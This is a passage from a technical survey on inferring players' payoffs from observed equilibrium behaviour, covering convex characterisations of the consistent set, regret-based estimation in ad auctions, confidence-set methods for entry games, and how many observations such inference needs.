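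Koh applied both concepts to the locations of McDonald's and Burger King restaurants in the United States. Some common assumptions about what the chains know were too strong and left no consistent payoffs. With no assumption about their information, the set of consistent payoffs was too large to be useful. Koh obtained informative results by assuming that McDonald's knows its own profit shifters accurately and that Burger King knows at least their distribution. This is plausible if McDonald's is better at researching locations.

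Under the same assumptions about information, the set from Bayes stable equilibrium had at most 5% of the volume of the set from Bayes correlated equilibrium. Koh measured volume by multiplying the lengths of all the parameters' intervals, so moderate reductions in each length can greatly reduce the volume. With ten parameters, for example, shortening every interval by 26% would reduce the volume to about 5%.

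The extra precision depends on firms being able to change their decisions cheaply. Koh assumes the cost of opening or closing a restaurant is negligible compared with long-run profits. If a chain keeps a disappointing restaurant open because it has signed a long lease, the stability condition does not hold, and the analyst will overestimate how profitable the location is or underestimate the harm from competition. Bayes correlated equilibrium is more robust because it allows firms to regret their decisions after seeing what their rivals did.

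## When can the whole consistent set be computed?

The methods described so far test one candidate at a time, so the analyst has to search for candidates that pass. In *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett instead describe the whole consistent set with a manageable list of constraints that a computer can search directly. They can do this because their observer sees the full equilibrium distribution in each of several slightly different versions of a game, which is the richer data described in the first section.

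### Several versions of one game

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to open in each of several similar towns where it has no rivals. Before tax, it would earn g in a typical town, in thousands of dollars a month. Differences between the towns that the observer can't see raise or lower this profit by up to 0.5. The towns also charge different taxes, which the observer knows. If the firm opens where the tax is 4, then g − 4 + 0.5 can't be negative, so g is at least 3.5. If it stays out of a town where the tax is 6, g is at most 6.5.

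Data from more towns can narrow this range. If the firm opens in a town with a tax of 5.4 but stays out of one with a tax of 4.6, g must be between 4.9 and 5.1. Unlike data from a single equilibrium, these data also determine the scale of the profit and rule out g = 0, because the observer knows the taxes in dollars.

In the general setting, an underlying two-player game G has l versions, G¹ to Gˡ. The observer sees a correlated equilibrium eᵏ of each version, and knows a bound δ on how far the versions are from G. A candidate game is δ-consistent if there are payoffs for all the versions such that:

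- eᵏ is a correlated equilibrium of version k, for every k;
- the versions are within a distance δ of the candidate, after subtracting any known changes such as taxes;
- each version gives the players the expected payoffs that the observer saw, if the data include them.

Ziani and colleagues measure distance in two ways. The maximum distance is the largest difference in any single payoff and suits differences that never exceed a known limit. The sum-of-squares distance adds the squared differences over all payoffs and versions. It suits differences that are usually small but occasionally large.

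The observer has to supply δ, and a wrong choice can give misleading results. With the last two towns, δ = 0.3 would require g to be at least 5.1 and at most 4.9, which no value satisfies. Choosing δ = 2 would be too cautious, because it would allow any g from 3.4 to 6.6.

### Why a computer can search the set

The equilibrium conditions are linear in each version's payoffs, as they were for a single equilibrium. The maximum distance adds only linear conditions, because it requires every payoff in every version to be within δ of the candidate's corresponding payoff. The sum-of-squares distance adds one convex quadratic condition. The description is sharp because these conditions are the definition of δ-consistency written out.

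The description also stays fairly short. With ten actions per player and 50 versions, it has 10,200 unknown payoffs and 9,000 equilibrium inequalities, an ordinary size for optimisation software. Searching the set is a linear programme under the maximum distance and a second-order cone programme under the sum-of-squares distance. A second-order cone programme allows limits on the length of a vector as well as linear conditions, and computers solve both types of problem efficiently.

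The observer can therefore find a consistent game, or show that none exists, without guessing at candidates. This problem is convex, unlike the search over candidates in the 2011 setting, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

Assuming correlated equilibrium does not enlarge the consistent set in this setting, even if the players choose independently. If eᵏ is a product of independent strategies, the Nash conditions and the correlated-equilibrium conditions put the same restrictions on payoffs. The assumption enlarged the set in the entry game only because the analyst did not observe the equilibrium and had to allow for correlated play that never happened.

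### The closest fit and tests of the game's form

An observer who doesn't know δ can minimise it as a variable in the programme, which finds the game that explains the data with the smallest differences between versions. In the towns example, the smallest δ that explains the data is 0.4, which leaves only g = 5. The true differences may be larger than this minimum, so it is not a safe value to use for δ.

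The observer can also test whether the game might have a particular form, as long as linear conditions describe that form. In a zero-sum game, for example, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so G₁(i, j) = −G₂(i, j) for every outcome. In an exact potential game, a single function Φ captures both players' incentives. It satisfies

Φ(i, j) − Φ(i′, j) = G₁(i, j) − G₁(i′, j),

and a matching equation for player 2. The observer adds the relevant conditions and minimises δ again. If the minimum exceeds the known bound, no consistent game has that form. The same procedure works for any payoff formula that is linear in its parameters.

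Data that contain only equilibria always pass such a test, because the game that always pays zero is both zero-sum and a potential game, and it fits any play. Known changes to payoffs, such as taxes, can rule out the zero game, but the test then depends only on the players' incentives. For example, suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 2. Both players would gain from mutual cooperation, so their interests are not opposed. But subtracting 1 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates makes the game zero-sum without changing the incentives, so the original game would pass the test for zero-sum games.

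Data on expected payoffs make the test stricter. If the underlying game is zero-sum and every payoff in each version is within δ of the corresponding payoff in the underlying game, the two players' expected payoffs in each version must sum to between −2δ and 2δ.

### Computing the diameter

The diameter of the consistent set is the largest difference in any one payoff between two of its members. For each payoff, the algorithm in Ziani and colleagues solves a programme to find two consistent games that differ in that payoff as much as possible. It then reports the largest of these differences. Two players with m₁ and m₂ actions have 2·m₁·m₂ payoffs in total, so the algorithm solves 2·m₁·m₂ programmes, or 200 if each player has ten actions.

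If the diameter is small, every consistent game is close to the true one. If it is large, no other method can guarantee a more precise answer from the same data and assumptions.

Without payoff data, the diameter is infinite unless the observer restricts the payoffs, because adding the same nonstrategic payoffs to every version changes neither the equilibria nor the distances. Setting the payoff of one action to zero, as in entry games, removes this ambiguity. The 2·m₁·m₂ separate results also show how well the data determine each payoff.

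### Recovering the game from payoff data

Suppose the observer also learns each player's expected payoff in each version. Let a be the list of the row player's m₁m₂ payoffs in the true underlying game, and aᵏ the corresponding list in version k. Let â and âᵏ be the lists for any other consistent game. Both explanations must give the expected payoff that the observer saw, so eᵏ·aᵏ = eᵏ·âᵏ, and therefore

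eᵏ·(a − â) = eᵏ·[(a − aᵏ) + (âᵏ − â)].

With the maximum distance, no entry in the square brackets can exceed 2δ in size. Since eᵏ is a probability distribution, the right side is an average of these entries, so it can't exceed 2δ either. Now take m₁m₂ observed equilibria and make them the rows of a square matrix E. Every entry of E(a − â) is at most 2δ in size. If E has an inverse, then

largest error in any payoff ≤ 2·‖E⁻¹‖∞·δ.

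To calculate ‖E⁻¹‖∞, one adds up the absolute values in each row of E⁻¹ and takes the largest total.

A similar argument works for the sum-of-squares distance. The differences a − aᵏ, taken over all versions, have a combined length of at most √δ, and so do the differences âᵏ − â. Their sum therefore has length at most 2√δ, and averaging with the probabilities in eᵏ cannot increase it. It follows that the length of a − â is at most 2·‖E⁻¹‖₂·√δ, where ‖E⁻¹‖₂ is the largest factor by which E⁻¹ can stretch a vector. The paper states a tighter bound, √(2·‖E⁻¹‖₂·δ), but its proof doesn't support it.

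In the entry game from the first section, for example, the three Nash equilibria and the correlated equilibrium that puts probability 1/3 on every outcome except joint entry give four rows for E. Firm 1's expected payoffs in them are 1, 0, 0 and 1/3. Solving the four equations gives firm 1's payoffs: 0 if neither firm enters, 1 if it enters alone, 0 if firm 2 enters alone and −1 if both enter. The observer can therefore infer from the data that staying out pays zero, without having to assume it.

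For these four equilibria, ‖E⁻¹‖∞ is 19, so if the versions differ from the underlying game by up to 0.01, the error in each recovered payoff is at most 0.38. The payoff from joint entry is the hardest to recover because joint entry happens in only one of the four equilibria, and there only with probability 1/8.

### Why varied observations matter

If the players use a different pure outcome in each version, E is the identity matrix, ‖E⁻¹‖∞ is 1, and the error is at most 2δ. If each of four equilibria puts probability 0.7 on a different outcome and 0.1 on each of the others, the bound is 4δ. If each instead puts 0.26 on a different outcome and about 0.247 on each of the others, the equilibria are nearly identical and the bound rises to 224δ.

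This bound is large partly because games that fit the same data can differ widely, as a variant of an example in Ziani and colleagues shows. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the row player's expected payoffs in these four nearly identical equilibria are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. A game that always gives the row player zero fits, since shifting every payoff in each version up or down by 0.1 reproduces the data. So does a game that gives the row player 15 when the column player chooses column 1 and −15 otherwise. The column player chooses the two columns almost equally often, so this game's expected payoffs are only 0.2 and −0.2, and changes of 0.1 again reproduce the data. The two games differ by 15 in every payoff, while the bound guarantees a difference of at most 22.4.

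More versions help little if the players behave almost identically in all of them. Small differences in payoffs often lead to small changes in behaviour, so the equilibria can be uninformative when δ is low. Known changes such as large taxes can provide the needed variation in behaviour, and so can multiple equilibria. Multiple equilibria make inference harder when an analyst sees only one outcome per market, but here they can make it easier because the same payoffs then generate several different equations.

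E also has no inverse if some outcome never occurs in any version. Ziani and colleagues suggest assuming that such outcomes have lower payoffs than any outcome that occurs, then recovering only the payoffs of observed outcomes. This assumption is wrong in, for example, a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation never occurs in equilibrium but gives both players higher payoffs than mutual defection.

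### Simulations

The 2016 paper first simulates an entry game in which each firm earns 5 if it enters alone and −10 if both enter. The observer sees equilibria from 500 versions of the game, in which normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ affects both of these payoffs for each firm. The bound on the sum of squares is high enough to hold with about 99% probability. The consistent set shrinks as σ falls. In the simulations with known payoff changes, making those changes larger, within reason, also centres the set better on the true values. This is because larger changes create versions in which a firm behaves differently, while small ones leave the firms with the same equilibria to choose from.

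A sum-of-squares bound leaves imprecision that more data do not remove. Suppose firm 1 enters alone in every version, and the observer sees its profit each time. The bound has to cover four noisy payoffs per version, so it is about 4lσ² for l versions. The squared deviations of firm 1's observed profits from their average add up to only about lσ². The remaining 3lσ² allows firm 1's underlying profit to be up to 1.7σ from that average, however many versions there are. An analyst who assumed that the noise averages zero could estimate this profit with a standard error of σ/√l, or about 0.04σ with 500 versions. The method does not make this assumption, so it is much less precise.

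Another simulation, with σ = 0.5, tests whether the game could be zero-sum when the observer is not told that it is an entry game. The test measures a game's distance from zero-sum by adding the two players' payoffs for each outcome and summing the absolute values of the four totals. With payoffs of 5 and −10, the true distance is 30. The data rule out distances below 21 if the observer sees expected payoffs, and below 15 if the observer sees known payoff changes instead. The observer can therefore reject the zero-sum hypothesis by a wide margin, but both lower bounds understate the true distance.

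The largest simulations use Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms can choose any quantity, so there are infinitely many possible deviations. But if costs are convex and the price function has a suitable shape, one equation per firm describes the equilibrium. In the simulations, the price is 1 − 0.05 times total output, and firm i has an unknown cost aᵢ per unit. Firm i's output qᵢ is optimal when

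1 − 0.05·(total output) − 0.05·qᵢ = aᵢ.

For example, if ten firms each produce 1.8 units, each must have a unit cost of 0.01.

With ten firms whose costs were around 0.01, the average diameter was 0.0033 after one observation, 0.00033 after ten and 0.000066 after 100. The observer's uncertainty fell from a third of the typical cost to less than 1% of it. With 50 firms and 50 observations, a laptop took less than 1.5 seconds to find a consistent game and a few minutes to compute the diameter. When the observer allowed ten firms' costs to be polynomials of degree 10 or 12 instead of linear, finding a consistent game still took less than a minute.

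These results are good evidence that the method is fast, but it is accurate partly because the problem is easy. The observer knows the price function exactly and, because costs are linear, can use each observation to work out every firm's cost in that version of the game. The only remaining uncertainty is how much that version differs from the underlying game. If the cost curve could have any shape, an observation would reveal only the cost of producing one more unit at the observed output.

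### Comparison with the 2011 method

| | Beresteanu and colleagues | Ziani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Outcome frequencies across many markets | The full equilibrium distribution in each version, usually with expected payoffs or known payoff changes |
| Unobserved shifters | A distribution known up to a few parameters | Any differences within a known bound |
| Behaviour | Nash equilibrium in the main application, with other concepts possible | Correlated equilibrium |
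| Payoffs | A formula with a few parameters | Any payoff table, with a linear formula as an option |
| Result | A test of one candidate | A description of the whole set, which a computer can search and measure |

The 2016 method is fast because the data supply the equilibria that the 2011 test has to compute. It solves a different problem and doesn't make the original one any easier.

If firms use only pure strategies, the outcome in a market is the whole equilibrium, so the analyst can treat each market as a version and needs only one outcome from each. But the method then ignores how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a firm entering alone earns 0 on average, unobserved differences between markets raise or lower profits by up to 3, and all four outcomes occur somewhere. With the maximum distance, a rival's entry could then change the firm's profit by anything from −3 to 3, whether both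 firms entered 2% of markets or 60%. The 2011 test can use these frequencies because it assumes a distribution for the shifters.

Treating each outcome as an equilibrium is also wrong if firms sometimes randomise. Two such firms may both enter and lose money, and the analyst would conclude that both expected to profit from joint entry.

### Games with many players

With many players, the full payoff table is too large to use, and even writing down the observed equilibrium may be impractical. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid both problems in games with a compact description. They assign values to a few events, let the players' actions determine which events occur, and add up the values of those events to get a player's payoff. If a shop's profit depends only on its own choice and those of four neighbours, 2⁵ = 32 numbers describe it. If 30 drivers choose between two roads and the delay depends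 only on how many drivers use each road, 60 numbers describe the delays.

The observed equilibrium also needs a compact description. Independent strategies have one, since the observer can record each player's probabilities separately. A mixture of a manageable number of independent strategy combinations also has one.

Let v(A, L) be the value to a driver of using road A when L drivers use it in total. If the drivers choose independently, one who sometimes takes road A must satisfy

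Σ_L Pr(L − 1 others use A)·v(A, L) ≥ Σ_L Pr(L − 1 others use B)·v(B, L).

This condition is linear in the unknown values. Calculating the probabilities by listing every combination of the other drivers' choices would take 2²⁹ steps, but a computer can add one driver at a time. If driver j uses road A with probability pⱼ, then

Pr(L of the first j use A) = pⱼ·Pr(L − 1 of the first j − 1 use A) + (1 − pⱼ)·Pr(L of the first j − 1 use A).

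This takes only a few hundred steps. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that similar shortcuts exist for several other families, including games on networks and games in which players share machines. They can also combine observations from different days, for example when some roads are closed, but they assume that the underlying values stay exactly the same. Ziani and colleagues' method allows the values to vary within a bound. They point out that adding Kuleshov and Schrijvers' conditions to it makes it possible to find consistent games and compute the diameter for large compact games.

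The observer still has to know who affects whom, because finding a structure that fits is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a game in which one of three players has a link to a particular neighbour. Each possible link stands for one way of making the clause true, so finding links and payoffs that fit all the games solves the formula.

### Players who are still learning

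Players in a changing environment may not have reached an equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies auctions for advertising space next to search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bids generally win better positions. An advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position. The auction records give each advertiser's bid and the number of clicks other bids would have brought, but not the value of a click to the advertiser.

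They assume only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned it much more over the whole period. Suppose that switching to a fixed bid b′ would have changed the average number of clicks by ΔP(b′) and the average cost by ΔC(b′). Then a value per click v is compatible with regret of at most r if, for every b′,

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + r.

For example, suppose a lower bid would have lost an advertiser 20 clicks a day and saved $30, while a higher bid would have gained 20 clicks and cost $50 more. If the advertiser has no regret, the value of a click, v, must be between $1.50 and $2.50. If the regret, r, can be up to $5 a day, the range widens to $1.25 to $2.75. The pairs (v, r) that satisfy all the conditions form a convex set, which is easy to compute because only v and r are unknown.

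This assumption about behaviour is weaker than correlated equilibrium, because it requires only that a player could not have gained much by using one fixed action throughout. But the data don't determine how much regret to allow, and the range of values depends on that choice.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from the Bing accounts of nine advertisers that changed their bids often. For each advertisement, they chose the value that implied the smallest regret relative to the earnings of the best fixed bid. About 30% of the advertisements in an account were compatible with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values.

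These estimates could not be checked, because nobody outside the firms knew what a click was worth to them. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the approach in a controlled auction experiment. Its estimates were at least as accurate as those from standard equilibrium assumptions. But the assumption fit participants with high values, who did minimise regret, better than those with low values, who bid significantly too much.

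### Min–max methods

If the observer needs only one set of parameters, a min–max method can be simpler than describing the whole consistent set. For a candidate θ, the method finds each player's most profitable deviation from the observed play and adds up the gains. If x̂ is the observed play and Uᵢ is player i's payoff, the total is

R(θ) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)].

The total of the players' largest possible gains is zero exactly when x̂ is a Nash equilibrium at θ, so the method minimises this total over θ. Barbara and colleagues describe related 2024 work by Goktas and coauthors, which recovers a single pair of payoff parameters and a Nash equilibrium consistent with the observed behaviour. That approach requires querying the payoffs during the calculation.

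*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) uses this total for payoffs that are linear in θ, which makes R convex. The algorithm starts from some θ, then repeatedly computes each player's best response to the others' observed actions and adjusts θ to raise the payoffs of the observed actions relative to those of the best responses. It never needs to compute an equilibrium, and it can handle continuous actions, where a list of all possible deviations would be infinite. Since θ = 0 makes R zero for any play, the observer has to exclude it, for instance by requiring non-negative parameters that sum to one.

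If the data contain errors, no parameter may explain them exactly, but R still has a minimum. Feik and colleagues tested the method on simulated Cournot competition with 20 firms and seven markets. It predicted behaviour accurately from noisy and inconsistent observations, while an established method based on the players' first-order conditions gave degenerate estimates.

If several values of θ make R zero, the algorithm stops at or near one of them, and which one may depend on its starting point. To learn how far apart these values are, the observer would have to find the largest and smallest values of each parameter while keeping R at zero, much as the diameter algorithm does for payoff tables.

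## How much can finite data say about the consistent set?

The methods so far take the outcome probabilities as known. An analyst usually has only frequencies from a limited number of markets or rounds of play. The 2011 test is very sensitive to the difference between these frequencies and the true probabilities because it accepts a candidate only if a maximum is exactly zero.

In the entry game with uniform shifters, for example, both firms enter 25% of markets, and every consistent candidate satisfies (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) = 0.25. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 markets, both firms enter 260, which is well within sampling error. An analyst who treats 26% as the true probability will accept only candidates with (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) = 0.26. The two curves do not intersect, so the estimated set excludes every consistent payoff vector.

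With normal shifters and pure strategies, every candidate implies that exactly a quarter of markets are empty. This is impossible in a sample of 1,001 markets, because 1,001 is not divisible by four, so all candidates fail.

### Confidence sets from outcome data

The usual solution is to reject a candidate only if it fails by more than chance could plausibly explain, and the remaining candidates form a confidence set. In the supplement to their 2011 paper, Beresteanu and colleagues show how to construct one with a procedure that Donald Andrews and Xiaoxia Shi developed for conditional moment inequalities. These are inequalities between averages that must hold at each value of an observed variable, as the 2011 condition must hold at each value of the observed shifters x.

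For N markets, the analyst calculates

m(θ, g, u) = (1/N) Σᵢ [u′w(yᵢ) − E(h(Q_θ, u) | xᵢ)] g(xᵢ),

where u′w(yᵢ) is the score in direction u of the outcome in market i. The second term in the brackets is the highest average score that the candidate allows, which the analyst computes or simulates from the model as before. The function g gives each market a non-negative weight that depends on its observed shifters.

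The weights are necessary because a shifter such as market size may take a different value in every market, leaving no group of identical markets in which to measure frequencies. A single average over all markets could hide a failure. Suppose half the markets are in large cities, where the observed score is 0.05 above the candidate's limit, and the rest are in small towns, where it is 0.10 below. The overall average is 0.025 below the limit, but weighting by a function g that counts only large cities reveals the failure.

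The test statistic combines many such functions:

T(θ) = ∫ max over ‖u‖ = 1 of [√N · m(θ, g, u)]₊² dΓ(g).

Here [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, and Γ determines the weight on each g. The analyst keeps θ if T(θ) is no larger than a critical value.

Suppose that, in the shop game without observed shifters, both shops open in 292 of 400 towns, or 73%. The candidate θ = 0.2 allows at most 70%, so T = 400 × 0.03² = 0.36. If the true frequency were 70%, T would exceed 0.57 in about 5% of samples, so the analyst keeps the candidate at the 95% confidence level. Repeating the test for other values of θ gives a confidence set of all θ above about 0.19. If the analyst had treated 73% as exact, the set would have included only θ of at least 0.23, wrongly excluding some consistent candidates if the true frequency were 70%.

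The critical value depends on which inequalities are close to binding. The candidate θ = 0.2 also implies that both shops open in at least 50% of towns. Allowing for chance violations of both limits raises the rejection threshold from 73.8% to 74.5%. But 73% is about ten standard errors above the lower limit, so that limit is almost certainly irrelevant. Andrews and Shi's generalized moment selection procedure largely ignores such inequalities when setting the critical value, which makes the confidence set smaller.

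A confidence set can contain many candidates that exact data would rule out. In the entry game with normal shifters, θ = (−1, −1) violates the inequality for direction (1, 0, 0, −1) by 0.0081. With 2,742 markets, the number of routes in Ciliberto and Tamer's airline data, the standard error of the average score would be 0.0094, larger than the violation. Rejecting this candidate with 80% probability would take about 23,000 markets, even if the analyst knew in advance which direction to check.

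The procedure also requires the markets to be independent draws from one distribution. The 2011 theorem places no restriction on the selection rule, but Kaido and Zhang (2025), in *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, point out that such sampling assumptions restrict it indirectly. The assumption may fail if airlines follow one custom on some routes and another elsewhere, for reasons the analyst can't treat as random.

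### Covering each candidate or the whole set

A 95% confidence set can mean two things. The supplement's version contains each consistent candidate in at least 95% of large samples, but it may miss different candidates in different samples. A stricter version contains the entire consistent set in 95% of samples.

Suppose the consistent values of one parameter form a long interval, and the analyst estimates its two ends with independent errors. If the analyst extends the estimated interval by 1.645 standard errors at each end, it covers any given value in the true interval in at least 95% of samples, but it covers the whole interval in only about 90% (0.95²). Covering the whole interval in 95% of samples requires extending each end by about 1.95 standard errors.

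If the aim is to learn the true payoffs, covering each candidate is enough, because only one candidate is true. Covering the whole set is better for a claim about all consistent payoffs, such as that a policy would raise profits under any of them. Beresteanu and colleagues note that existing methods can cover the whole set when the model reduces to a finite list of inequalities, as with pure strategies, and the analyst has grouped the observed shifters into categories. These methods are by Victor Chernozhukov, Han Hong and Elie Tamer, and by Joseph Romano and Azeem Shaikh.

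The margin of 1.645 is too small if the interval is very short. If it is nearly a single point and both estimated ends have the same error, the true value can fall outside on either side, and coverage drops to 90%. Econometricians therefore look for methods with uniform coverage, meaning that one sufficiently large sample size works for all the distributions they consider, including those where the consistent set is almost a point.

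An analyst who wants an estimate of the set rather than a confidence set can use a 50% confidence level, which keeps the estimate from being systematically too small. The analyst can also accept every candidate whose distance from the data is below a tolerance that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The supplement shows that an estimator of this kind gets arbitrarily close to the consistent set with enough data.

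### Newer methods and single parameters

For models with a manageable list of inequalities, *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) recommends a 2017 review by Ivan Canay and Azeem Shaikh for the theory and a 2023 user's guide by Canay and coauthors for practice. Longer lists need larger critical values because at least one inequality is more likely to fail by chance. The simplest method in *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* allows a failure of about 3.5 standard errors for the 254 inequalities of a three-firm game, and about 5.3 for a million inequalities. The critical value grows slowly, but each extra inequality still makes it harder to detect a failure of the others.

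Botosaru and colleagues avoid the list. Their statistic is the total variation distance between the sample frequencies and the distributions that the candidate allows. They find the critical value by resampling the data many times and recalculating the maximum over scoring systems, penalising those in which the candidate passes comfortably. Each resample requires only one linear programme. The confidence set covers each consistent candidate uniformly, even if some outcomes have zero probability. The method requires outcomes and observed variables to take only finitely many values. In simulations of a probit model of individual choices, it rejected consistent candidates no more often than intended.

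An analyst often cares about only one component of θ, such as how much a rival's entry hurts firm 1. The simplest approach is projection, which means building a confidence set for all the parameters and reporting the smallest and largest values of that component in the set. The resulting interval is valid but can be wider than necessary. In an ordinary problem where eight parameters each have a single consistent value, it is about twice as wide.

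Subvector inference instead tests each value of the parameter of interest directly, by checking whether any values of the other parameters fit. *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (2019) and *Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) develop fast methods for inequalities that are linear in the other parameters. The standard entry game does not have this form, because normal probabilities are not linear in the payoffs.

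Kaido and Zhang's method does apply to entry games with pure strategies. They split the markets in half and estimate θ from one half. On the other half, they divide the likelihood at this estimate by the highest likelihood among values of θ that satisfy the hypothesis being tested, such as θ₁ = −1. An incomplete model allows many likelihoods for each θ, so they use the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. They then swap the halves and average the two ratios.

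If the hypothesis is true, this average has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 20 in at most 5% of samples. The critical value for a 5% test is therefore 20, whatever the sample size. The test is valid even if the selection rule differs arbitrarily between markets. Kaido and Zhang acknowledge that they did not design the test to be optimal, since both the split and the general bound on the ratio make false hypotheses harder to reject.

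Which method is practical can also depend on computing time. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, simulated 7,017 airline markets with two continuous observed variables and pure strategies. Three versions of the Andrews–Shi test took from about 1 to 15 minutes per candidate. At the speed of the middle version, the 200,000 tests in the longer search described earlier would take 1.8 years on one processor. With three variables, the test was infeasible.

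Kaido and Molinari's own test took a quarter of a second. For each candidate θ, it finds the distribution closest to the estimated frequencies among those the model allows, then calculates the score, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with θ. The score averages zero at the best-fitting values of θ, so the test rejects a candidate if the sample average is too far from zero, using the same critical value for every candidate. The target was to reject a consistent candidate in 5% of samples when the model was correct. This test did so in 2.8%, and the Andrews–Shi test in 6 to 7%.

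### Observing actions from one equilibrium

An observer who sees many rounds of one game between the same players faces a different problem. Barbara and colleagues study two players with n actions each, who use the same independent strategies in every round. The observer sees only their actions and knows that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. (The paper uses losses, which players minimise. Reversing every sign turns them into payoffs and does not change the required sample sizes.)

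The observer wants to estimate the consistent set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is a level of precision, not a payoff shifter. An estimate is within ε if every payoff table in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε in each payoff.

When the players use an exact Nash equilibrium, no finite number of rounds is enough in general to estimate the consistent set accurately, because the set can jump as described earlier. Against a column player who always chooses column 1, the condition a₁₁ ≥ a₂₁ becomes a₁₁ = a₂₁ if the row player uses row 2 with any probability π above zero. The payoffs a₁₁ = 1 and a₂₁ = −1 satisfy the inequality, but the closest pair that satisfies the equality is 0 and 0. At least one payoff has to change by 1 or more, so no estimate can be less than 0.5 from both sets.

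If the row player uses row 2 with probability π in each round, the probability that row 2 never appears in m rounds is (1 − π)ᵐ. When π is one in a million, this probability is still 37% after a million rounds and falls to 5% after about three million. For any number of rounds, if π is small enough, row 2 will probably never appear.

This result rules out an accurate estimate of the consistent set, but a valid confidence set is still possible. In the example, an observer who has never seen row 2 can report all payoffs with a₁₁ ≥ a₂₁, which include those with a₁₁ = a₂₁. An observer who has seen row 2 even once can report the equality. The reported set always contains the true payoffs, but it may be much larger than the consistent set.

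### How many rounds are enough?

The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that the players use every action in their strategies with at least some probability π_min. Barbara and colleagues show that the required number of rounds is then of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is roughly the number of rounds needed to see every action in use, and the second is the number needed to estimate their probabilities. The paper proves that no method can do better than this order when ε is below 1/384, and that a simple method matches it up to logarithmic factors. The method treats the observed frequencies as the players' true strategies and returns every payoff table for which those strategies form an equilibrium.

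The example where the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/3 shows why this is accurate once the observer knows which actions are in use. The row payoffs (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) are consistent because both rows earn 0 on average. Suppose the observed frequency of column 1 is 0.35. Row 1 then appears to earn 0.025 and row 2 −0.025, so these payoffs are not in the estimated set. But raising both of row 2's payoffs by 0.05 makes the rows equal again, so a nearby payoff table is in the set. In general, the error in the row player's payoffs is at most four times the sum of the errors in the column player's probabilities.

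Players who are still learning, or who ignore small gains, may reach only an α-approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than α by switching to another action. Allowing for this removes the jump between an inequality and an equality. In the two-row example, let d = a₁₁ − a₂₁. If the row player uses row 2 with probability π, always choosing row 1 would gain πd, so d can be at most α/π. When π is below α/2, this limit is above 2 and has no effect, because payoffs differ by at most 2.

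The limit does matter for slightly larger π. With α = 0.1, a probability of 5% allows any d up to 2, but 5.75% allows only d up to 1.74. To estimate payoffs to within 0.05, the observer has to tell these two probabilities apart, which takes nearly 10,000 rounds if the chance of error is kept at 5% in each case.

For approximate equilibria, the number of rounds that suffices is of order

(n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α) + √n · log(1/δ)/(εα).

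When ε is small relative to 1/√n, the first term dominates, and it matches a lower bound that holds for every method, proved for α below 1/4 and ε of at most 1/128. A simpler argument would give α² in the denominator. Barbara and colleagues improve on it by noting that a player in an approximate equilibrium can only rarely use actions that are much worse than the best one. The frequency of rare actions has little sampling error, so these actions distort the estimated set less than the simpler argument allows.

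The table shows the first term for δ = 0.05, using natural logarithms.

| Actions per player, n | Precision, ε | Allowed gain, α | Rounds, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52,000 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 92,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 104,000 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 208,000 |
| 10 | 1/128 | 0.1 | 2,100,000 |

In the first row, the calculation is (10 + 3.0)/(0.0025 × 0.1), and the second term of the formula would add only about 1,900 rounds. Since ε = 0.05 is above 1/128, this many rounds is sufficient but may not be necessary. The constant is also unknown, so the numbers are more useful for comparing cases than for planning a study. Under exact play with π_min = 0.01, the figure is about 5,500 rounds, roughly a tenth as many.

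Even without a lower limit on the players' probabilities, an observer of an exact equilibrium can choose some α above zero and estimate the larger set of payoffs for which the play is an α-approximate equilibrium. This set contains the true payoffs, but with α = 0.1 it also contains every table with all payoffs between −0.05 and 0.05, whatever the players do, because no player in such a game could gain more than 0.1 by switching.

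### When the model is wrong

More data reduce sampling error but can't correct a false assumption. Kaido and Molinari give an example in which even a tiny measurement error leaves no consistent payoffs. In their entry game, a yes-or-no market characteristic makes competition more harmful, and the analyst wants to know by how much. The model predicts that both firms enter exactly 25% of the time in markets without the characteristic, but the data misrecord the characteristic in a small share of markets.

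Suppose that both firms enter 16% of markets with the characteristic, and that 1% of the markets recorded as lacking it actually have it. Both firms then enter 24.91% of the markets recorded as lacking it, rather than 25%. No candidate can explain the difference, so the consistent set is empty. In practice, the analyst would probably never notice, because a one-sided 5% test would need more than 600,000 of these markets to have an even chance of detecting the error.

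Kaido and Molinari propose estimating the set of parameter values that fit best, which they call the pseudo-true set. They judge fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The pseudo-true set equals the consistent set when the model is correct, and it is never empty, even when the model is wrong. In the earlier case where both shops open in only 45% of towns, it contains every positive θ because they all fit equally badly. This correctly shows that the data are uninformative about θ under the model, whereas an empty set would show only that the model is wrong.

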